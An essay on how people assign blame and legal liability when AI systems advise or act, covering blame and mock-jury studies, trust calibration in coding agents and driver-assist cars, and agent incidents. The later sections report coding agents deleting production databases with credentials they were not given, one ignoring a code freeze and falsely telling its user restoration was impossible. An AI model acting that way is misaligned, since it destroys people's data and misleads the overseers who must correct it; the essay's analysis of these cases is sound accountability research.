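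In both roles, participants rated the AI and the human about equally on blame, causing the outcome and owing compensation. They saw the humans as more responsible for the task itself, in the sense of having the authority, skills and duty to do it properly. Most of all, participants wanted whoever advised or decided to justify the decision, and they expected this of an AI judge as much as of a human one.

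Lima and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups, so they could have tested whether an AI gets more blame for deciding than for advising, but they reported only how the AI compared with a human within each group. They also did not ask the first group to rate the judge who had followed the advice, which would have shown how much blame stayed with the person who had the final say. Blame was low for everyone, perhaps because so many other things influence whether a defendant reoffends.

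### What bad advice does for the person who takes it

Even a system that only gives warnings can reduce the responsibility people assign to its user. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to +100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower and the assistant 47 points higher if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

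The opposite result would have been plausible, since a warning gives a driver a better chance of avoiding the crash. When the driver avoided it, participants credited the assistant and the driver about equally.

Longin and colleagues then asked another 194 people about a warning system without AI. The driver's rating after a crash was 17 points lower when that system was active, but the difference could have been due to chance, and participants did not assign responsibility to the system. Participants in both experiments described the device as a tool. Even if the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, persuades people that an agent is like a hammer, they may still blame it.

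*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) had people pay to punish others, whereas blaming someone in a story costs nothing. Participants first chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth money, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some had read advice beforehand, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one of the options. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish these choices, and each point they spent took three from the person they were punishing.

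| What the selfish person had read | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

People who followed selfish advice were punished about a fifth less, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. When Leib and colleagues asked how responsibility should be divided, participants assigned slightly more to a human adviser than to an AI one, but they weren't willing to spend money to act on that difference.

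"The computer told me to" therefore works as a partial excuse, about as well as blaming a colleague does. The experiment doesn't show whether the excuse would work better or worse for a mistake than for a selfish choice. It also doesn't show whether people would punish the adviser, because they could punish only the person who made the choice.

In the advice studies so far, the amount of work left to the person stayed roughly constant. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reduced it in steps. In the study, 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating facts. A human reviewer confirmed the recommendation in every version of the story, but did less of the thinking with each step. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7.

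| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Responsibility of the reviewer | Responsibility of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

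Blame on the reviewer fell most when the AI began to recommend an outcome, even though the reviewer could still reject it. This fits the bank theft, in which blame also depended on who made the choice rather than who performed the final act. It is some evidence against the idea that people automatically blame the nearest human, since participants blamed the reviewer less when the reviewer had little real influence. But Liu and Li told participants exactly how much influence the reviewer had, and early news reports of an accident seldom include that information.

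Liu and Li acknowledge several limits of their study. The versions of the story changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. Participants were aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city. They were chosen from 318 people screened to get 300, and the researchers no longer have records showing why they dropped the other 18 or whether those people had already read a version of the story.

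### Mock juries and the doctor who disagreed

Mock-jury studies are closer to a courtroom because participants answer a question like the one a juror must answer. The studies here come from medicine, where many lawyers had expected doctors to avoid unusual AI advice because juries would punish them for following it.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A lower rating means a higher risk of liability.

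Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| The AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
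| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Doctors got the best ratings when they accepted advice to give the standard dose. Those who rejected that advice were rated much lower, but the low rating reflects their departure from normal practice as well as from the AI's advice. The last two rows are more informative. In 2020, a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on an AI's advice got a better rating than one who ignored the AI and gave the usual dose. By 2023, there was no clear difference in either country. Neither result supports the fear that juries will punish doctors for taking unusual advice from an AI.

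The penalty for rejecting standard advice also fell among Americans, from 1.9 points to 0.7. People may have become less impressed by medical AI in those three years, but the two studies worded the question slightly differently, so the change is only suggestive.

Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too preferred a colleague who accepted standard advice to one who rejected it, by 6.03 to 5.31.

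Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a radiology experiment with more than 1,300 participants. The experiment, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, measured something closer to a verdict. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sues.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
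|---|---|
| Nothing; the story had no AI in it | About 56% |
| The AI had missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI had missed it too, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI had found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleeding each time. An AI that also missed it helped the defence a little, while one that had detected it hurt the defence a great deal. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right, which would explain why participants became more forgiving when they learned the AI's error rate.

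The follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that 282 people read about the same missed bleeding, which the AI had flagged correctly. For half of them, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the others, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the one who read it twice.

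The second radiologist had missed the bleeding twice, so participants were judging the effort as well as the result. They may have valued the independent first reading or just the extra time, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, a hospital can reduce its doctors' legal risk by requiring a reading before the AI's result appears, as the FDA already does for software that marks mammograms.

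These results are worrying alongside the finding that doctors tend to follow wrong advice. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI fares much worse in court than one who makes the same mistake by agreeing with it. Grayson Baird, another member of the team, told Penn State that this gives radiologists reasons not to disagree with the AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests. A hospital that counts on its doctors to correct the AI would be relying on people who have a strong reason not to disagree with it.

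These mock juries all judged doctors who had received advice, not cases in which the AI acted, such as when an eye test sends a patient home or a chatbot renews a prescription. The results mostly concern how a doctor responded to an AI, so they may not apply at all where there is no doctor to respond. The nearest evidence is a real verdict, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the supervising driver.

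### From blame to a verdict

Most malpractice cases settle, so juries decide few of them. But Tobia and colleagues point out that the parties settle on terms that reflect what they think a jury would do. A hospital's lawyer who believes 75% of jurors would side with the patient will offer more than one who believes 53% would.

A finding of negligence also requires more than blame. In both the US and Germany, the patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The medical experiments are about breach, and Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute.

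Courts usually start to assess causation with the "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. People can assign blame quite differently. When Brown ordered the bank theft, participants put the likelihood of the loss at 24 out of 100 without him and 22 without the AI. They therefore judged the two about equally necessary, but gave him almost twice as much blame as the AI.

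Many people's actions can pass the but-for test, including those of Brown's parents, so a court still has to decide which ones count as legal causes. Carro and Lagnado cite legal scholars who argue that judges and juries often decide this by common sense, which allows intuitions about choice and control to influence a verdict. Jurors may still think that an AI caused the harm autonomously, even though California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing this.

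The biggest difference between the experiments and a trial is that participants could blame the AI, whereas a court cannot order software to pay. When the AI chose the theft, participants gave it 74 points of blame, more than they gave anyone else in the story. Participants in work by Lima, Cha and colleagues wanted to punish machines to some extent, but mostly doubted that this would deter the machines or satisfy anyone's wish for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own the assets needed to pay compensation.

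Jurors who divide the fault among the defendants must therefore assign the AI's share to someone else. The Miami jury assigned percentages only to the driver and Tesla, not to Autopilot itself. The experiments don't show who would generally get that share. It might go to the developer, whom participants readily saw as a cause, but adding the developer to the story barely reduced what they assigned to the AI. A user who got 50 points when participants could also blame the AI might get far more from a jury that could blame only the user and a company.

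### The same mistake, advised and carried out

An experiment could settle most of this if it kept the mistake constant and changed only the system's role. Suppose a chatbot handles the renewal of a blood pressure drug for a patient whose kidneys have got worse. It overlooks the latest blood test, and the patient ends up in hospital. Mock jurors would each read one of four versions:

1. The chatbot recommends the renewal, and a doctor writes the prescription.
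2. The chatbot prepares the prescription and sends it after a doctor approves.
3. The chatbot sends it, and a doctor who is monitoring the system could have cancelled it.
4. The chatbot sends it, and no doctor is involved until the patient falls ill.

The chatbot selects the treatment in every version and nobody intends harm, which would remove the main problems with the bank theft. Jurors would first decide whether the doctor in the first three versions had been negligent, and then divide 100% of the fault among the doctor, the clinic and the company that made the chatbot. In a second set of the same four versions, they could also assign a share to the chatbot. Comparing the sets would show who receives more of the fault when jurors can't assign any to the chatbot.

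If half the jurors found against the doctor in one version and 60% did in another, the researchers would need about 390 people per version to detect the difference reliably, or roughly 3,100 for all eight, which is fewer than Lima, Cha and colleagues recruited. Some of the jurors should also hear opposing experts and deliberate in groups, since people may change their minds when they have to defend a number to eleven others.

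If the doctor's share of the blame hardly changed between writing the prescription and approving it, but fell sharply once the chatbot could send it without approval, then jurors would be blaming the doctor for signing, however little thought went into the signature. If the share stayed high even for a doctor who was only monitoring, jurors would be treating that doctor much as prosecutors treated the safety driver in Tempe. Clinics would then have good reason to keep their staff out of that role unless the company agreed in advance to cover the claims.

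## Does users' trust match what the system can safely do?

A clinic whose doctors no longer supervise its chatbot is trusting the chatbot to renew prescriptions alone, much as the online shop trusted its agent with server settings at night. Whether that is a mistake depends on how well calibrated the trust is, meaning how closely it matches the system's reliability at the task.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define misuse as relying on automation in conditions that don't suit it, often without realising, and disuse as rejecting automation that could do the job. The shop misused its agent by letting it change a limit that nobody had checked against the database. A company that still has an engineer restart every frozen web server by hand, after the agent has proposed the right restart 300 times, may be an example of disuse. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of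 degree. A company can, for instance, let an agent act freely on the staging system but only advise on production.

It is harder for users to judge how much to trust a system when it acts by itself, because they have less evidence of how well it works. An engineer who receives advice can compare each proposed setting with what she knows, and every small mistake she finds shows her where the model is weak. If the model acts by itself, she mostly learns that no problem has appeared yet. In 1995, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, but nothing seemed wrong to the crew, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground.

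### Five hundred runs without a failure

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure in one run out of 1,000, and failures are independent of each other. A user then has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no failure in 500 runs.

| True failure rate | Average number of failures in 500 runs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
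| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

Five hundred runs without a failure are good evidence that the agent fails less than once in 100 runs. They do little to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, although the first would cause ten times as many outages. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a user would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Even this calculation assumes that the user notices every failure. If she notices only one in five, perhaps because the others stop a backup from running without any visible sign, the chance that the record looks perfect to her rises to about 90%. The calculation also assumes that all runs are equally risky, but the risk usually varies from run to run.

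Advice would give her more to learn from. If one proposal in 50 contained a smaller mistake, 500 proposals would contain about ten, and by checking the proposals she could work out which settings the model tends to get wrong. But if she caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, she would find one or two.

### How people use Claude Code as they gain experience

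Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some of the best data on trust in agents. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, so the agent never stopped to ask permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

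Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. That is plausible for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but less so for the longest 0.1% of turns, which by January 2026 ran for more than 45 minutes, because few people can watch attentively for that long.

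The other interpretation is that users have become complacent. They may have stopped checking because nothing has gone wrong so far, and may interrupt mainly when the agent annoys them. The Decoder leaned toward this interpretation in its heading for the figures, which said that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise in interruptions is only limited evidence of good supervision. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing to approve it. After they switch to automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users object less often overall.

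People also interrupt the agent for many reasons. Anthropic had its model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is a form of supervision. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group more trusting.

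Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence for the favourable interpretation. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is what we would expect if they relied on the agent more as it became more reliable. Among customers, though, the encouraging sign was a rise in interventions, so the number of interventions alone can't show whether users' trust matches what the agent can safely do.

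Knowledge of the subject seems to help too. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, an expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions and a novice's about five. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent, so the two measures overlap somewhat. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

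Other figures are more consistent with complacency. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users rejected 7% of permission prompts. By August the rate had fallen to 3%, and Anthropic suggested that many users were clicking by reflex. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. That may be sensible on a disposable test machine, but the figures don't separate those users from people working on production systems.

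### Telling good supervision from complacency

To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record which actions they stop as well as how many.

| What to measure | If supervision is improving | If complacency is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test errors that researchers plant in the agent's work | Users catch more of them with experience | Users catch fewer |
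| Interruptions in sessions with automatic approval | They cluster around risky actions | They mostly follow delays and visible errors |
| Where users allow automatic approval | On tasks where the agent has a good record | Everywhere at once, including production |
| Harmful changes that users discover only later | Fewer per 1,000 actions | More per 1,000 actions |

The third row is the closest to a direct test of calibration, and Anthropic has some related data. Among developers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If agents fail most often on complex tasks, people should be more involved in those. But the lower figure may just mean that nobody can approve every step of a very long task.

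Users may not know how much they rely on an agent, so asking them probably wouldn't help. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a data set with a coding agent and made a policy recommendation. Four of the decisions in the analysis had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one each analyst's agent would favour. The analysts, who didn't know this, went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

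Afterwards, more than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues showed that people can leave most of an analysis to an agent and still sincerely describe it as their own work. Staff who do this may also sincerely tell their manager that they are checking the agent properly. The study didn't show that anyone trusted the agent too much, because both answers were reasonable.

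### Drivers who treat the car as self-driving

Drivers of partly automated cars have had longer to form habits, and their beliefs can be compared with crash records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems that require the driver to watch the road at all times. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

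None of the three cars could drive itself. IIHS thinks design and marketing probably contributed to the gap between 53% for Super Cruise owners and 12% for ProPILOT Assist owners. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, and its name suggests an assistant. The owners also differed in age and sex, so the journal article on the survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, cautions that the results may not generalise. Super Cruise already used a camera to check that drivers were looking at the road, so monitoring drivers' eyes evidently doesn't correct their beliefs about the car.

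The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Tesla's Autopilot and what it could do. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

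NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 crashes with good enough data. In 82% of 135 crashes, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. Tesla's cars checked for hands on the wheel, and people can keep a hand there without paying attention.

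The regulator blamed the design as well as the drivers. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from staying involved. The name also suggested that the driver was not in control. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' overreliance was misuse, but Tesla had encouraged it. Crash records can't show how common such misuse was, because they leave out every inattentive trip that ended safely. Those trips probably matter a lot because each one gives the driver another reason to think looking away is fine.

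Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. The problem persisted in September 2026, when a Democratic lawmaker urged the agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving system, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

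Better monitoring could catch some of these drivers, but systems differ widely. In the tests for IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus's Teammate sounded an alarm and flashed a warning after four seconds, and began to slow the car after 16. Seven other systems had not given two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 15 seconds. A car at 60 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in that time. In at least 90 of the 109 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, a driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared would have hit it before any of those seven systems gave both kinds of alert.

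Another option is to keep drivers involved, so that they need fewer alerts. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* draws on a survey of owners of these four systems. Owners choose their cars, so a survey can't establish that being able to steer with the system on made them more attentive. But the idea fits the wider evidence that people supervise better when they still do part of the work.

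### Reluctance to let software decide

Drivers and programmers tend to rely more on automation as they use it, yet psychologists have often found that people avoid software even when it does better than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

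In *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) reviewed research on algorithm aversion and distinguished software that advises from software that performs the task. Across the studies, people used human support more often than algorithms and judged humans' actions more favourably. In a later paper, *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, they describe conflicting evidence that people reject algorithms' decisions more often than humans' decisions, but that many prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

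One explanation is that people object more to losing the final say than to the software itself. An engineer may ask a model which connection limit to use but refuse to let it change the limit. This explanation fits many experiments but remains uncertain, because researchers have measured aversion and preference in different ways and on different tasks. Someone who rejects an algorithm's decision about parole but accepts its advice about the weather may do so because they care more about parole, rather than because they want the final say.

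In medical experiments, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019, *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*) found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, partly because they thought AI would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human professional's decision. Whether an AI advises or acts can therefore matter more to patients than whether AI is used at all.

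People may behave differently when they need an actual test. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial of 164 young people with diabetes. One group received an autonomous eye test during a visit to the diabetes clinic, and the other was referred to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second. The families had agreed to join the trial, so they were probably more open to AI than most. The result also largely reflects the convenience of not making another appointment, but convenience is also why many people switch on Autopilot or automatic approval.

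Clinicians' acceptance of autonomous software probably depends on what it replaces. A family doctor who orders an autonomous eye test gets a diagnosis that nobody at the clinic could have made, but when an eye specialist is asked to hand over the same photographs, the software makes a decision the specialist would normally make. The specialist may also have better reasons than a patient to doubt the result.

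These findings are easier to reconcile if they concern different moments. People tend to trust an acting system less than an advisory one when they first consider giving up a decision, especially one about their own body, or after seeing the system fail. They come to rely on it more once it has worked for months and saves them effort. The same person could therefore be too cautious at the start and too trusting a year later, even if the system hasn't changed.

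### Failures that only the developer can count

A patient can't correct this by paying closer attention. Someone who has the eye test once a year gets only ten results in a decade, and if one is a wrong all-clear, they may not find out until their sight gets worse. Patients have to base their trust on trials such as the one behind the FDA's authorisation.

Companies that use agents are in a slightly better position, but they too need outside evidence. Suppose 10,000 companies each run the same agent 500 times, and it fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average. About 5,000 runs will fail, yet around 6,000 of the companies will see no failures. Those companies could reasonably conclude from their own records that the agent can work unsupervised, and only the developer could tell them otherwise. This strengthens the case for holding developers accountable for failures that no single customer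 could have predicted.

But the developer first has to learn of the failures. Tesla did not learn of every crash that involved Autopilot, even severe ones, because its cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device went off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. An agent that sets a wrong connection limit may not trigger any automatic report, so its developer may hear about the outage only if the customer traces it to the agent and reports it.

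## Can an error be traced to a responsible party when no one approved the action?

On the morning after the outage, the shop's staff need to find out what happened, what caused it, and who should have prevented it. The server's records may show within minutes that the connection limit went from 100 to 400 at two o'clock. Learning why the model chose 400 will take longer. Even with both answers, people could disagree about whether the engineer, her manager or the developer should have stopped the change.

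Being able to trace a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that government software with hand-written rules makes decisions easier to trace but also makes accountability more diffuse.

### What a signature settles

When an AI system only advises, a signature or a click usually identifies someone who should have prevented the error. The shop's engineer and the colleague who accepted her pull request each approved one specific change and could see the number 400 in it. Their approval doesn't show why the model proposed 400, and people often approve things they haven't really checked. But they have to explain the decision, and if something misled them, they can point to it.

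When the model acts alone, the nearest equivalents to a signed approval are the earlier decisions to install the agent, give it a password and leave it in autonomous mode. To replace the signature, the company would have to record who made each decision, when, and what power they meant to give the agent. This record is less specific than a signature. An investigator can ask an engineer who signed a change about the value 400, but if no one signed, can only ask her manager whether it was reasonable to let an agent change server settings at all.

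Approval by a second model would not provide a responsible party. The model may well catch more errors than a person would, but Ghanem argues that current governance rules don't allow anyone to delegate accountability to a model.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The fullest account of how it lost its database comes from its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job on the staging system when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. It looked for a token, which is a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. With that token, one command deleted the live database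 and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. (Some reports put this on 25 April, the day Crane wrote his post.)

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of the customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its database and began to rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newer data could still be recovered because Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Railway's chief executive said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

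Nobody disputes what happened. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command Crane published. But four companies contributed to the loss.

| Company | What it contributed | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | The model chose deletion as a fix, though nobody had asked it to delete anything | No statement by the end of April, as far as reporters knew |
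| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool, Cursor | The tool's safeguards did not stop the command | The same |
| Railway, the cloud provider | The token had full access to the account, and the command deleted data at once, with no way to undo it | Blamed a "rogue customer AI" with too powerful a token, but restored the data and changed the command |
| PocketOS, the customer | It kept the token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers |

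Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) read Railway's account as an admission of some fault. That seems fair, because Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the command the agent used bypassed this delay. Railway has since extended the delay to the command.

The companies disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane says nothing warned him that it could also delete live data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the most powerful kind. Both can be right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there. A token for the staging system alone would have protected the live database, but a customer who wanted one only for managing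 web addresses may not have found it.

A Railway customer had a similar accident eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong live volume with the same command while trying to fix a fault. The customer called this their own mistake and mentioned no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data permanently and that the 48-hour delay covered only the website. The missing delay was therefore a danger to people as well as agents, and at least one Railway employee knew about it.

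Nobody approved the deletion at PocketOS, but several parties share responsibility for it. A token with narrower permissions, a delayed deletion or a model that stopped to ask would each probably have prevented most of the harm. The delay seems the easiest of these to provide, since Railway had already built it for its website, so Railway seems to bear a good share of the responsibility. PocketOS should probably bear some as well, for the token and the backups. Assigning a share to Anthropic or Cursor is harder without knowing how often the same model, in the same tool, does something like this.

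### A confession written afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Futurism warned that Crane's account depends heavily on this self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable.

A language model writes a reply by predicting what text should follow the conversation so far. When Crane asked his question, the conversation contained the agent's rules, its command and the news that the command had been disastrous. The model could reread this record, as Crane could, but it didn't include the calculation that had produced the choice. The confession is therefore new text, written to fit events already known. It may be correct, but the model could have written something equally contrite if the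 real cause had been different.

In its confession, the agent also stretches one of the rules it quotes. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. A sensible agent would be just as careful with a database, but a court deciding what Cursor's safeguards covered would need the rules themselves rather than the agent's summary.

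In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's service, which lets customers build software by chatting with an AI. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, Replit's agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not restore it, but he was able to check this claim by trying Replit's restore function, which worked.

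### Replit's apology and Amazon's correction

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company began separating customers' test and live databases automatically. Responsibility was easier to assign than in the PocketOS case because Replit supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them, and Lemkin had done little except give an instruction that the agent ignored.

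Amazon responded differently to an incident of its own. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon published a correction that attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It said the event had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

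Amazon's argument is partly right. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, and the access controls explain how that was possible, but they don't explain why Kiro deleted it. If an engineer repairing the fault by hand would almost never have done that, Kiro's behavior was also a cause. "User error" is mainly a claim about who should have prevented the interruption, so it doesn't rule out the AI as a cause.

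Calling the incident "user error" made little difference to accountability, because Amazon had built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service. Amazon also responded at the organisational level by requiring a second person to review access to production. But if a customer's copy of Kiro did the same thing, calling it "user error" would blame the customer.

### *Quoine v B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

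Courts have already had to deal with cases where software acted and no person knew about it at the time. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords without updating the part of its system that supplied market prices. Few orders remained, and the exchange automatically sold other customers' assets at the best price on offer. When B2C2's program lacked market data, it used a built-in price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

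Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had traded by mistake and B2C2 must have known it. But no person at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, and a program cannot know anything in the legal sense. In 2020 the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price to protect B2C2 if market data failed. He had not expected anyone to accept it by mistake, and he wasn't trying to exploit such a mistake. The court upheld the contracts and found that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have spotted the error at once.

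The majority's test works well for a program that does only what its author wrote. The programmer typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, so his reasons for doing so largely explain the trades. The trial judge said that the program had no mind of its own, and left open how the law should treat AI that might be said to have one.

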